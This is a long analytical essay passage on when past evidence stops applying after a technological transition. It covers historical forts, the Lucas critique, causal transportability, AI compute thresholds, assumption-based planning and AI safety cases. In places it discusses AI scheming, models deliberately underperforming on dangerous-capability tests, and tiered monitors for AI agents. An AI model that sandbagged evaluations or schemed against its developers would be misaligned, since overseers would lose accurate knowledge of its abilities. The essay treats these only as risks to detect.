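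Past success also hid what a protection depended on, most clearly with scurvy. James Cook lost no men to the disease on his voyage of 1772–75, but he had used so many remedies at once that nobody could tell which had worked. According to *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022), his success delayed the discovery of the actual cure. The pattern fits the other cases less well. No enemy had attacked Fort Pulaski before the war, so the fort had no record of its own to mislead anyone. With bombers, people were misled by a record of failure, because defenders had often missed them in peacetime exercises.

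The warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Sherman had to weigh two European trials against centuries of sieges, and an officer who had just used the new projectiles in battle called them unreliable. Wanting more tests was sensible. Gillmore turned out to be right about rifled guns but was badly wrong about mortars in the same plan.

### How often do protections fail?

These four cases are famous for what changed, so they cannot answer that question. But the same stories include some protections that kept working. At Tybee, the Union batteries stood behind a ridge of sand. Most of the Confederate shot buried itself in the beach or flew over them, and only one Union soldier died. That was a weak test of sand against rifled guns, since most of the fort's guns were smoothbores. But the following year Gillmore turned heavy rifled guns on Fort Wagner, a Confederate work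 of sand and earth near Charleston, and it withstood weeks of shelling. Sand kept much more of its protective value against rifled guns than exposed brick did.

The same selection makes warning signs look more useful than they are. Suppose, for example, that 100 protections are in use and ten fail within 50 years. Warnings appeared for nine of the ten that failed, but also for 45 of the 90 that held. A historian who studies only the failures will find that warnings came first in 90% of cases. But when someone sees a warning at the time, the chance of failure is only one in six, because nine of the 54 protections with warnings failed. Warnings are still informative, since only one of the 46 protections without a warning failed, but anyone who replaced a protection at every warning would act too soon five times out of six.

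To estimate how often protections fail, researchers would have to choose the protections before knowing what happened to them. They could take every coastal fort that an army considered secure in 1840, or every preventive measure in a navy's medical regulations for 1850. They would use documents from that date to list what each protection depended on, and decide in advance what counts as failure. Then they would follow all the protections for the same number of years and record new technologies, including those that came to nothing. Ciphers would suit this kind of study because cryptographers publish their assumptions and their successful attacks.

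The researchers would also need to separate protections that held from those that nobody tested. If an army retires a fort before anyone attacks it, the fort has neither succeeded nor failed. Similarly, a healthy crew after a three-week voyage doesn't show that the ship's lime juice worked, because scurvy takes longer than that to develop. Counting such cases as successes would make the failure rate look far too low, and they would probably have made up most of the data in the navy's records between 1860 and 1875.

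## Why can past evidence mislead after a transition?

The siege manual that made Fort Pulaski look safe fairly summarized real sieges, but only those with smoothbore guns. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s when they used old statistics on inflation and unemployment to predict the effects of a new policy.

### The Lucas critique

For some years after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists call this relationship the Phillips curve, and some concluded that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models behind this advice could not support it, however well they fitted past data.

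A simple version of the argument uses one equation:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages and prices. The rate at which unemployment settles when inflation matches expectations is u*, and a is how far unemployment falls for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds expectations.

Suppose u* is 5%, a is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. If the government pushes inflation up to 4%, unemployment falls to 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 4%, because firms see their prices rising, take it as a sign of demand for their own goods, and hire. After a while people expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation twice as high as before. To keep unemployment at 4%, the government would have to push inflation 2 points above what people expect every year. If people expect whatever inflation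 was last year, inflation would have to be 4%, then 6%, then 8%.

| Inflation | Unemployment while people expect 2% | Unemployment while people expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 3% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

A researcher whose records all come from years when people expected 2% has only the middle column. Those figures lie exactly on the line u = 6 − 0.5π, which doesn't include expectations. Because expectations never changed, the records are consistent both with expectations mattering and with their not mattering. Another century of the same kind of data would only make the estimates of the 6 and the 0.5 more precise, while a few years from the right-hand column would show whether expectations matter.

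In this example the slope of the line stays at 0.5 and the whole line shifts. In Lucas's own model, which is about output and prices, the slope changes too. Each seller sees the price of their own goods but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. They treat a fraction θ of any unexpected rise as real demand for what they sell, and produce more in response:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The variance τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to one another, and σ² measures how far the general price level strays from what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy makes σ² nine times as large as τ², θ falls to one tenth, and the same surprise has a fifth of its former effect on output. In the formula y = b(T) · x, b itself changes because sellers sensibly give less weight to a signal that has become less informative.

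Old estimates can also be too low. Other economists had calculated how much American firms would invest in response to a tax credit for buying equipment, assuming it was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one could have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one.

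Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters refitted their equations often and adjusted them for recent errors, so slow drift did little harm to their forecasts. But this record was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a policy nobody had tried. Economists needed to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, and he thought they could do this only where the policy was a settled rule that people understood.

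### How large is the effect in practice?

The argument is logically sound, but the effect it describes may not matter in a particular case. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economic literature that cited Lucas and reported in 1995 that they had found almost no evidence that the effect mattered in practice. Many Keynesian economists also attributed the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s to other causes.

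American monetary policy changed in the decades before 2005, yet equations fitted to older data often passed statistical tests of stability. Glenn Rudebusch showed that year that this was to be expected in plausible models, even if people look ahead, because the policy changes had been too modest to move the fitted equations much.

A critic who says an old result is wrong because "conditions have changed" needs to name what changed and give some reason to think the result is sensitive to it. But Rudebusch's explanation gives only limited support to those who still rely on the old result, because a relationship that survived several small changes may not survive a large one, such as the introduction of the heavy plough on clay soil.

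Lucas's equations drift because people adjust to a new policy. He mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate source of drift. Most of the cases here differ because with AI, the technology often changes first and people adjust to it afterwards, and each change can add error to an old estimate.

### When can a result be carried over?

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a researcher may apply a result from one population to another. The populations can be two cities, or the same place before and after a change. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that scientists usually list "threats" to applying a result this way but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it.

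In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way on people of the same age in both cities, the answer is a weighted average:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the population the researchers studied, and P* for probabilities in the new population they want to know about. The treatment is x and the outcome is y. The notation do(x) means setting the treatment to x for everyone, as in an experiment, rather than observing people who chose it. A group, here an age group, is z, and Σ_z means adding up over all the groups. P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome in group z under the treatment, and P*(z) is that group's share of the new population.

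Suppose a bank tests a warning that appears before customers send money to a stranger. Among customers who see it, 2% of those under 60 and 10% of those over 60 still pay a scammer within a year. In the city where the bank ran the test, 80% of customers are under 60, so the overall rate is 3.6%. In a town where half are over 60, the formula gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The bank can calculate this without a new experiment because only the mix of customer ages differs.

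Then scammers start to imitate the voices of customers' relatives, and people who believe a grandchild is in trouble click past the warning. If the rates rise to 8% and 25%, the true figure for the town becomes 16.5%, but the formula still gives 6%. Changing the weights can't fix this, because any weighted average of the old rates lies between 2% and 10%.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a marker, S, has an arrow to every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. An analyst who draws no arrow from S to the outcome is assuming that the treatment works the same way in both populations. If there is an arrow, and the researchers haven't measured anything that accounts for the difference, they can't use the old experiment to estimate the effect in the new population. They have to estimate it from new data collected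 there, and if hidden differences separate the people who take the treatment from those who don't, they need another experiment. Nobody can run that experiment before a capability transition, because the new population doesn't exist yet.

A change in a proxy doesn't always mean that a result needs adjusting. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles had recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills matter only because they correlate with age. They then find that New Yorkers score differently. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language sooner, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. The scores look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why they differ from those in Los Angeles.

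A proxy may also stop working because people have started to rely on it. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that once doctors accept cholesterol as a proxy for heart disease, drug companies have a reason to look for anything that lowers cholesterol. The link between cholesterol and heart disease was observed before anyone was targeting cholesterol.

### Training compute as a legal proxy for danger

Several laws now use training compute as a proxy of this kind for AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

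Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

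California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Developers must publish information about each new model above the threshold and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. US officials first used the 10²⁶ threshold in an executive order of October 2023, when no known model had reached it. President Trump later revoked the order.

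*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for thresholds based on training compute. Regulators would like to know which models need attention before training is finished. Compute is easy to count, developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it to some extent. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Most importantly, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler recommended the threshold as a first filter for choosing models to examine, but did not think regulators should use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

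That modest claim fits what California's legislators wanted from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. A threshold for that purpose can cover some harmless models, since the result is only extra paperwork. Missing dangerous models is worse, because their developers need not tell anyone outside the company about them.

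The filter depends on the condition that a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold. Its driver is the state of training methods. Training compute stands to capability roughly as language skills stood to age, and the same reasoning applies:

P*(harm | c) = Σ_k P(harm | k) · P*(k | c)

Here c is training compute, k is a level of capability, P refers to the time when legislators chose the threshold, and P* refers to the present. The equation assumes that compute affects danger only through capability, and that a model of a given capability is as dangerous now as it was then.

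Suppose, with invented figures, that a highly capable model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and any other model has a 0.1% chance. When legislators set the threshold, 5% of models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations were highly capable, so a model trained with that much compute had about a 0.6% chance of causing serious harm. Better methods later raised the highly capable share to 60%. The risk at the same compute rose tenfold, to about 6%, although the first factor in the equation did not change.

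### What happened to the proxy

By 2025 there were signs that capability was becoming less closely tied to compute. Each earlier GPT model from OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ operations. GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI had released a few months earlier, disappointed many users.

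The philosopher Toby Ord argued that year that training compute thresholds failed to account for a growing share of what makes a system capable. Developers had found that a model does better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, writing out and checking many steps before it answers. This uses compute while the model runs, known as inference compute, which is not counted in the training total. Two models on the same side of a threshold could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much inference compute their users give them.

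Adding inference to the total would not help much. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if 1,000 copies of the 400-billion-parameter model above each wrote ten million tokens about one problem, they would use roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a four-thousandth of what the model's training took. The total would therefore barely change, even though the copies together might solve problems far beyond what one copy could solve in a single quick answer.

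The clearest evidence about training itself came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that a colleague of Kaplan's then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore fall below California's threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning.

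Kaplan also published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually longest stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Radar Digital notes that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the index scores come from different test set-ups, so the comparison between companies' models is rough. The three Sonnet models are better evidence, since one company made and measured them all.

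California's SB 53 can still apply despite the statement, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained even one model above that threshold is a frontier developer under the law and has to report critical incidents. But it does not have to publish the law's report on a new model below the threshold, however capable that model is.

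Compute still matters. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies use compute for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final training runs, so a firm's total can grow fast while many of its models stay under a limit on single runs. With the same methods, more training compute still produces a better model. In the terms used for clay and harbours, b is smaller than it was but still positive, so this is a weakening and not a reversal.

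The loss of slack matters most to plans that depend on monitoring large computer clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which proposes that countries publish advances in training methods because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, publication could help someone train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods cut the requirement to about a third, so matching it would still take around 10²⁶. If methods kept improving threefold every year, the figure would drop to 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

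### Moving the line or replacing it

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 and would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He put the leading models near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

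Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts that comparison, at least for most of Anthropic's models, but Sacks has a point about the future. As chips get cheaper, ordinary firms will cross any fixed threshold, while better methods will allow dangerous models to stay below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those dangerous models, but also more ordinary firms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, though the backlash came from safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

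SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. In November 2026, California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different proxy in November 2026. Each company would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids one weakness of counting operations. But the Sonnet figures show that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, and it can also overstate gains in capability. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates that OpenAI's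 loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capability.

Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that developers barred from lowering their loss further could turn to heavier reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. The Lucas critique applies here too, because loss and capability moved together in past models when developers had no reason to keep loss from falling, and a limit would give them one.

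Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators with access to the company would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's first figures for AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Such measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to define than a count of operations, and most are available only once a model exists.

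A California bill announced in December 2026 would still regulate compute, but by limiting the share that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent checkers would verify monthly safety reports. Quarterly changes could keep up with better methods, which a number written into a statute cannot do. However, the checkers would have to decide which computing counts as self-improvement, and a company's engineers may use the same chips and models for that and for all their other work.

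## How can an analyst find the conditions an argument depends on?

If someone had written down in 2023 which condition compute thresholds depend on and what kept that condition true, they would have known to watch for better training methods. Army planners, intelligence analysts and safety engineers have developed procedures for finding such conditions, mostly in plans and systems unrelated to AI.

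### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army used to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which made much less sense once the Cold War ended. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed starting instead from the assumptions behind the Army's existing plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method in five steps.

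Planners first list the assumptions about the future that their plan relies on. An assumption is important if they would have to change the plan significantly without it. They then look for plausible events that could make each important assumption false within the planning period, including events they don't expect. For each assumption vulnerable to such an event, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show the assumption becoming less likely to hold. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

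Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps using a plan for Friday dinner on a restaurant patio, and calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". The assumption of good weather is both load-bearing and vulnerable, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. If the diner's car is unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, while asking to borrow a neighbour's car if it breaks down is a hedging action. The plan also assumes that people will still be eating in restaurants on Friday, but this assumption is so unlikely to fail that it needs no signpost.

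The hard part is finding assumptions that nobody has noticed. Dewar recommends showing the list to an outsider and saying it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Outsiders often add one that had seemed too obvious to write down. Planning can also create new assumptions. For example, a company that modernises its factory to match a rival may come to depend on three years of steady interest rates. When a plan has succeeded for long enough, people forget which assumptions it depends on.

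In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a proposed military doctrine was based on the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this, and the United States kept its lead. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer that its plans relied on a continuing economic boom. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had got very far. Both assumptions were worth questioning, but the team could not have used the method to predict which would fail.

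### Assumption checks and premortems

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check. A summary of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* gives four steps: review the current line of analysis, spell out all its premises, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

*Key Assumptions Check*, a set of notes on the method, applies it to the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002. The working profile was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. A credible witness had reported the van, but the suburbs of Washington had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The example is better as an illustration of the check than as evidence that it works, because weak premises are easy to pick out once the culprit is known.

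*Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) describes how MacEachin, a CIA manager, asked analysts to name the "drivers" of a situation and the "linchpins" of their argument. Linchpins was his word for the assumptions about those drivers that the argument depends on.

Klein designed the premortem to help people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves (*Performing a Project Premortem*, 2007). The leader tells the team to imagine that its project has already failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, retold in *The premortem*, a team member who had been silent pointed out that a military planning program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers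 already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

A team looking for conditions that may not last could make the exercise more specific by having its leader say, "It is two years from now, and the system has caused the harm we called unlikely. Everything in our safety case was true when we wrote it. What changed?" Assuming that the safety case was true when written stops people from listing ordinary mistakes, which other reviews should catch.

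### Do these methods work?

There is little evidence on whether structured analytic techniques, such as the key assumptions check, improve analysis. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed intelligence staff in 2014 and found that none of their agencies routinely measured this. The experiments they found mostly tested techniques related to the key assumptions check rather than the check itself. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. A method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

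Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. But analysts who choose to use these techniques may be more thorough anyway.

Researchers have tested premortems more directly. Klein wrote that imagining that a future event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30%. *The premortem* points out that the 1989 experiment behind this figure counted the reasons people gave but did not assess their quality.

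In the most relevant later experiment, from 2016, teams of experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. *The premortem* reports that, compared with teams that brainstormed, teams using a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem, without spending longer on planning. But in one of its laboratory experiments, a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking people to imagine the worst case.

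People who run a premortem don't necessarily act on what they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main ones, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals. Premortems made them less confident but also more inclined to blame bad luck and other things outside their control. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

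That outward focus is a fault in someone pursuing a health goal. It might be some help to a team looking for outside conditions, as long as the team then asks what would cause the bad luck.

Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and suggested judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. That test is weak because people can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions. The evidence supports using these procedures to list candidate conditions, but an analyst still has to investigate each one separately.

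### Defeaters

Safety engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence might not support it. At the invented software firm, managers claimed that people read every code change, and cited the review logs as evidence. One defeater is that reviewers can sign the log without reading the code. Another is that engineers may start to write code faster than reviewers can read it. The managers could answer the first by testing reviewers on planted faults, but to answer the second they would have to explain what limits the engineers' output, which would lead them to the driver.

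In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers' or users' intentions. Their challenges to the safety case included the possibilities that capabilities would grow during the period a claim was supposed to cover and that the company would already have shipped products containing bad code.

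They also look for simplifications that everyone knows to be false but that are "true enough" for the decision. These often depend on temporary conditions, because a simplification can be true enough at one level of capability and badly wrong at the next. For example, the software firm's managers could safely treat the number of changes per day as fixed until the AI tool arrived.

Barrett and colleagues' analysis led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument, but they were trying out their own method. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, but have not yet given them to anyone.

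### What assumptions have people declared for AI?

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. This argument depends on assumptions, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three about testing an existing model and seven about using tests to forecast the next one. The forecasts rely on precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

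| Assumption | Could a developer justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for AI acting alone |
| A model that fails the test tasks would fail the dangerous task too | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for AI acting alone |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for AI acting alone |
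| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next model | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting alone |
| The test tasks measure the precursors well | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
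| Enough extra computing separates precursors from danger to leave time to act | No |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts of capability are accurate | Not without a track record |

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is not an AI developer. They want regulators to make developers publish such a list and justify each item to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. The rule is demanding because, by their own account, several of the items had no good justification at the time. They would still run the tests, because a test can reveal danger even when passing it is poor evidence of safety.

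Google DeepMind has declared some assumptions of its own. The main text of Shah and colleagues' April 2025 plan names five. Two are the "continuity" and "no human ceiling" assumptions described earlier, and the other three are these:

- Developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.

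The five assumptions don't cover everything the plan depends on. Shah and colleagues mention another in a discussion of misuse, that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models built by centralised developers. These capabilities might instead come from combining parts that are each easy to copy. A safeguard on one part would then achieve little, because a bad actor could rebuild that part without it. An analyst who read only the section headed "assumptions" would miss this one.

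### One assumption, step by step

"The current paradigm continues" is a good example assumption for the whole procedure, because Shah and colleagues explain what keeps it true and what would make it false. They use "current paradigm" to mean large amounts of computing and data, used for learning and search and made more efficient by new algorithms.

They give two reasons to expect the current paradigm to continue. First, the inputs behind past gains can plausibly keep growing at about their historical rates until 2030, and should keep producing gains. Second, the paradigm has a head start in money and expertise, and researchers have less reason to develop a rival while it keeps delivering progress. They saw no mature alternative showing similar promise.

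The assumption could fail in two ways. Progress could stall before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of DeepMind's safety research would then matter less, but so would the danger, and Shah and colleagues say their approach would "fail relatively gracefully". The later progress stalls, the less reassuring this is, because dangerous models could remain in use. Or a new paradigm could replace the current one, and many of DeepMind's plans would no longer be appropriate.

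The analyst has to look at how the plans work to see which would fail. In DeepMind's approach, AI helps people judge whether a system's actions are good, and developers use those judgements to train it. They also train it on cases where it is likely to go wrong. Once the system is in use, a monitor that needs little compute passes the most suspicious outputs to a more careful one that needs more. The training methods work best if a model gains its abilities and tendencies before release. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to learn a great deal while in use might change enough to undo any safety it got from training. They left this problem for later because models in 2025 seemed far from able to learn that much. Limits on which tools and files a system can reach depend much less on how it learned.

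A model that kept learning after release could still fit the broad definition of the current paradigm, since it would still be learning from data with a lot of computing. The stated assumption could therefore stay true while the methods said to depend on it failed. It is more useful to watch the narrower condition that models gain nearly all their dangerous abilities before release. That condition depends on models learning much less from use than from training.

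A signpost for that condition could be a repeated test. The developer would test a model on a fixed set of dangerous tasks at release, let copies with long-term memory work for a month without retraining, and then test those copies on the same tasks. It might decide in advance to treat the condition as failing if scores rise by more than half the usual gain between releases. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of an attempt to mislead. A model might deliberately do badly on the test, so evaluators would also have to look for unexplained improvement in its ordinary work.

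As a shaping action, the developer could limit how long any copy keeps its memory. As a hedge, it could practise returning to an earlier saved version and strengthen the access limits that would still work if the training methods failed. Shah and colleagues already favour safety measures that they could put in place quickly at any time. Those measures hedge against powerful AI arriving early, but they would help little if it arrived by a different route.

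The same news can undermine one assumption without affecting another. Anthropic's disclosure about the training of its 2026 models weakened the case for compute thresholds, but it doesn't count against the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, because DeepMind's definition of that paradigm includes better algorithms.

### Unstated assumptions and updated safety cases

The safety frameworks that companies publish contain much less of this. These documents set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%.

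One criterion is whether the company states the assumptions that its measures against loss of control depend on. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for acknowledging that such measures need assumptions, but it did not say which measure depends on which assumption. Its researchers had stated their assumptions far more fully in the April paper, but a research paper doesn't commit the company to anything.

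Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in risk outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or a fall in the cost of drawing out a model's abilities. Meta earned 25% for noting that lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time. Most of the companies had therefore made no clear public commitment to monitor the conditions their own safety arguments depend on.

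Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few people outside the companies have assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, want developers to revise safety cases continually. They argue that a fixed case suits a machine built to a precise specification, but not an AI model, because developers discover what the model can do after training it. A government department that buys an AI system may also depend on a model that another company can change without notice. Lee and colleagues propose templates that link each safety claim to live measurements, so that new test results or a model update trigger a revision. They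 give one example, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where the risks are far from catastrophic.

Feakins and colleagues would object to calling fixed safety cases traditional. They write that engineers in established industries are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. They also warn against "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. Automatic updates could make that worse if the case always looks current and nobody thinks about it.

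Live measurements also tend to cover the system, while the change that undermines the argument may happen outside it, as it did at Fort Pulaski. If a safety case relies on attackers being short of money or skill, somebody has to measure how much of each an attack now takes.

### When is "AI is different" a fair reply?

Critics of arguments for AI risk object that proponents can dismiss any reassuring evidence by assuming that a future system will have whatever powers the argument needs. When someone points out that past technologies spread slowly, proponents can reply that AI is different. They can also say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round a bottleneck that has always held, or that tomorrow's models will be different in kind from today's well-behaved ones.

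This is a fair complaint about many uses of the phrase, but historical comparisons can be just as careless. Electricity and television were not machines for doing mental work, so the fact that they didn't automate all of it is weak evidence about whether AI will.

An analyst who claims that some reassuring evidence has expired should name four things: the driver that kept the condition true, how AI changes that driver, whether safety rises or falls as a result, and an observation that would show the claim to be wrong. The claim that better training methods are making compute thresholds miss more of the dangerous models meets this standard. It would be wrong if developers' most capable models kept needing far more computing than the threshold. By contrast, the claim that "a superintelligent system would get round any safeguard" includes no driver, and no result from an existing safeguard could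 refute it. It might still be true, but it gives no reason to discard a particular piece of evidence.

Even a good claim of this kind rarely reduces the value of old evidence to zero. Let q be the probability that the condition has failed. The chance of harm is then:

P(harm) = (1 − q) · p₀ + q · p₁

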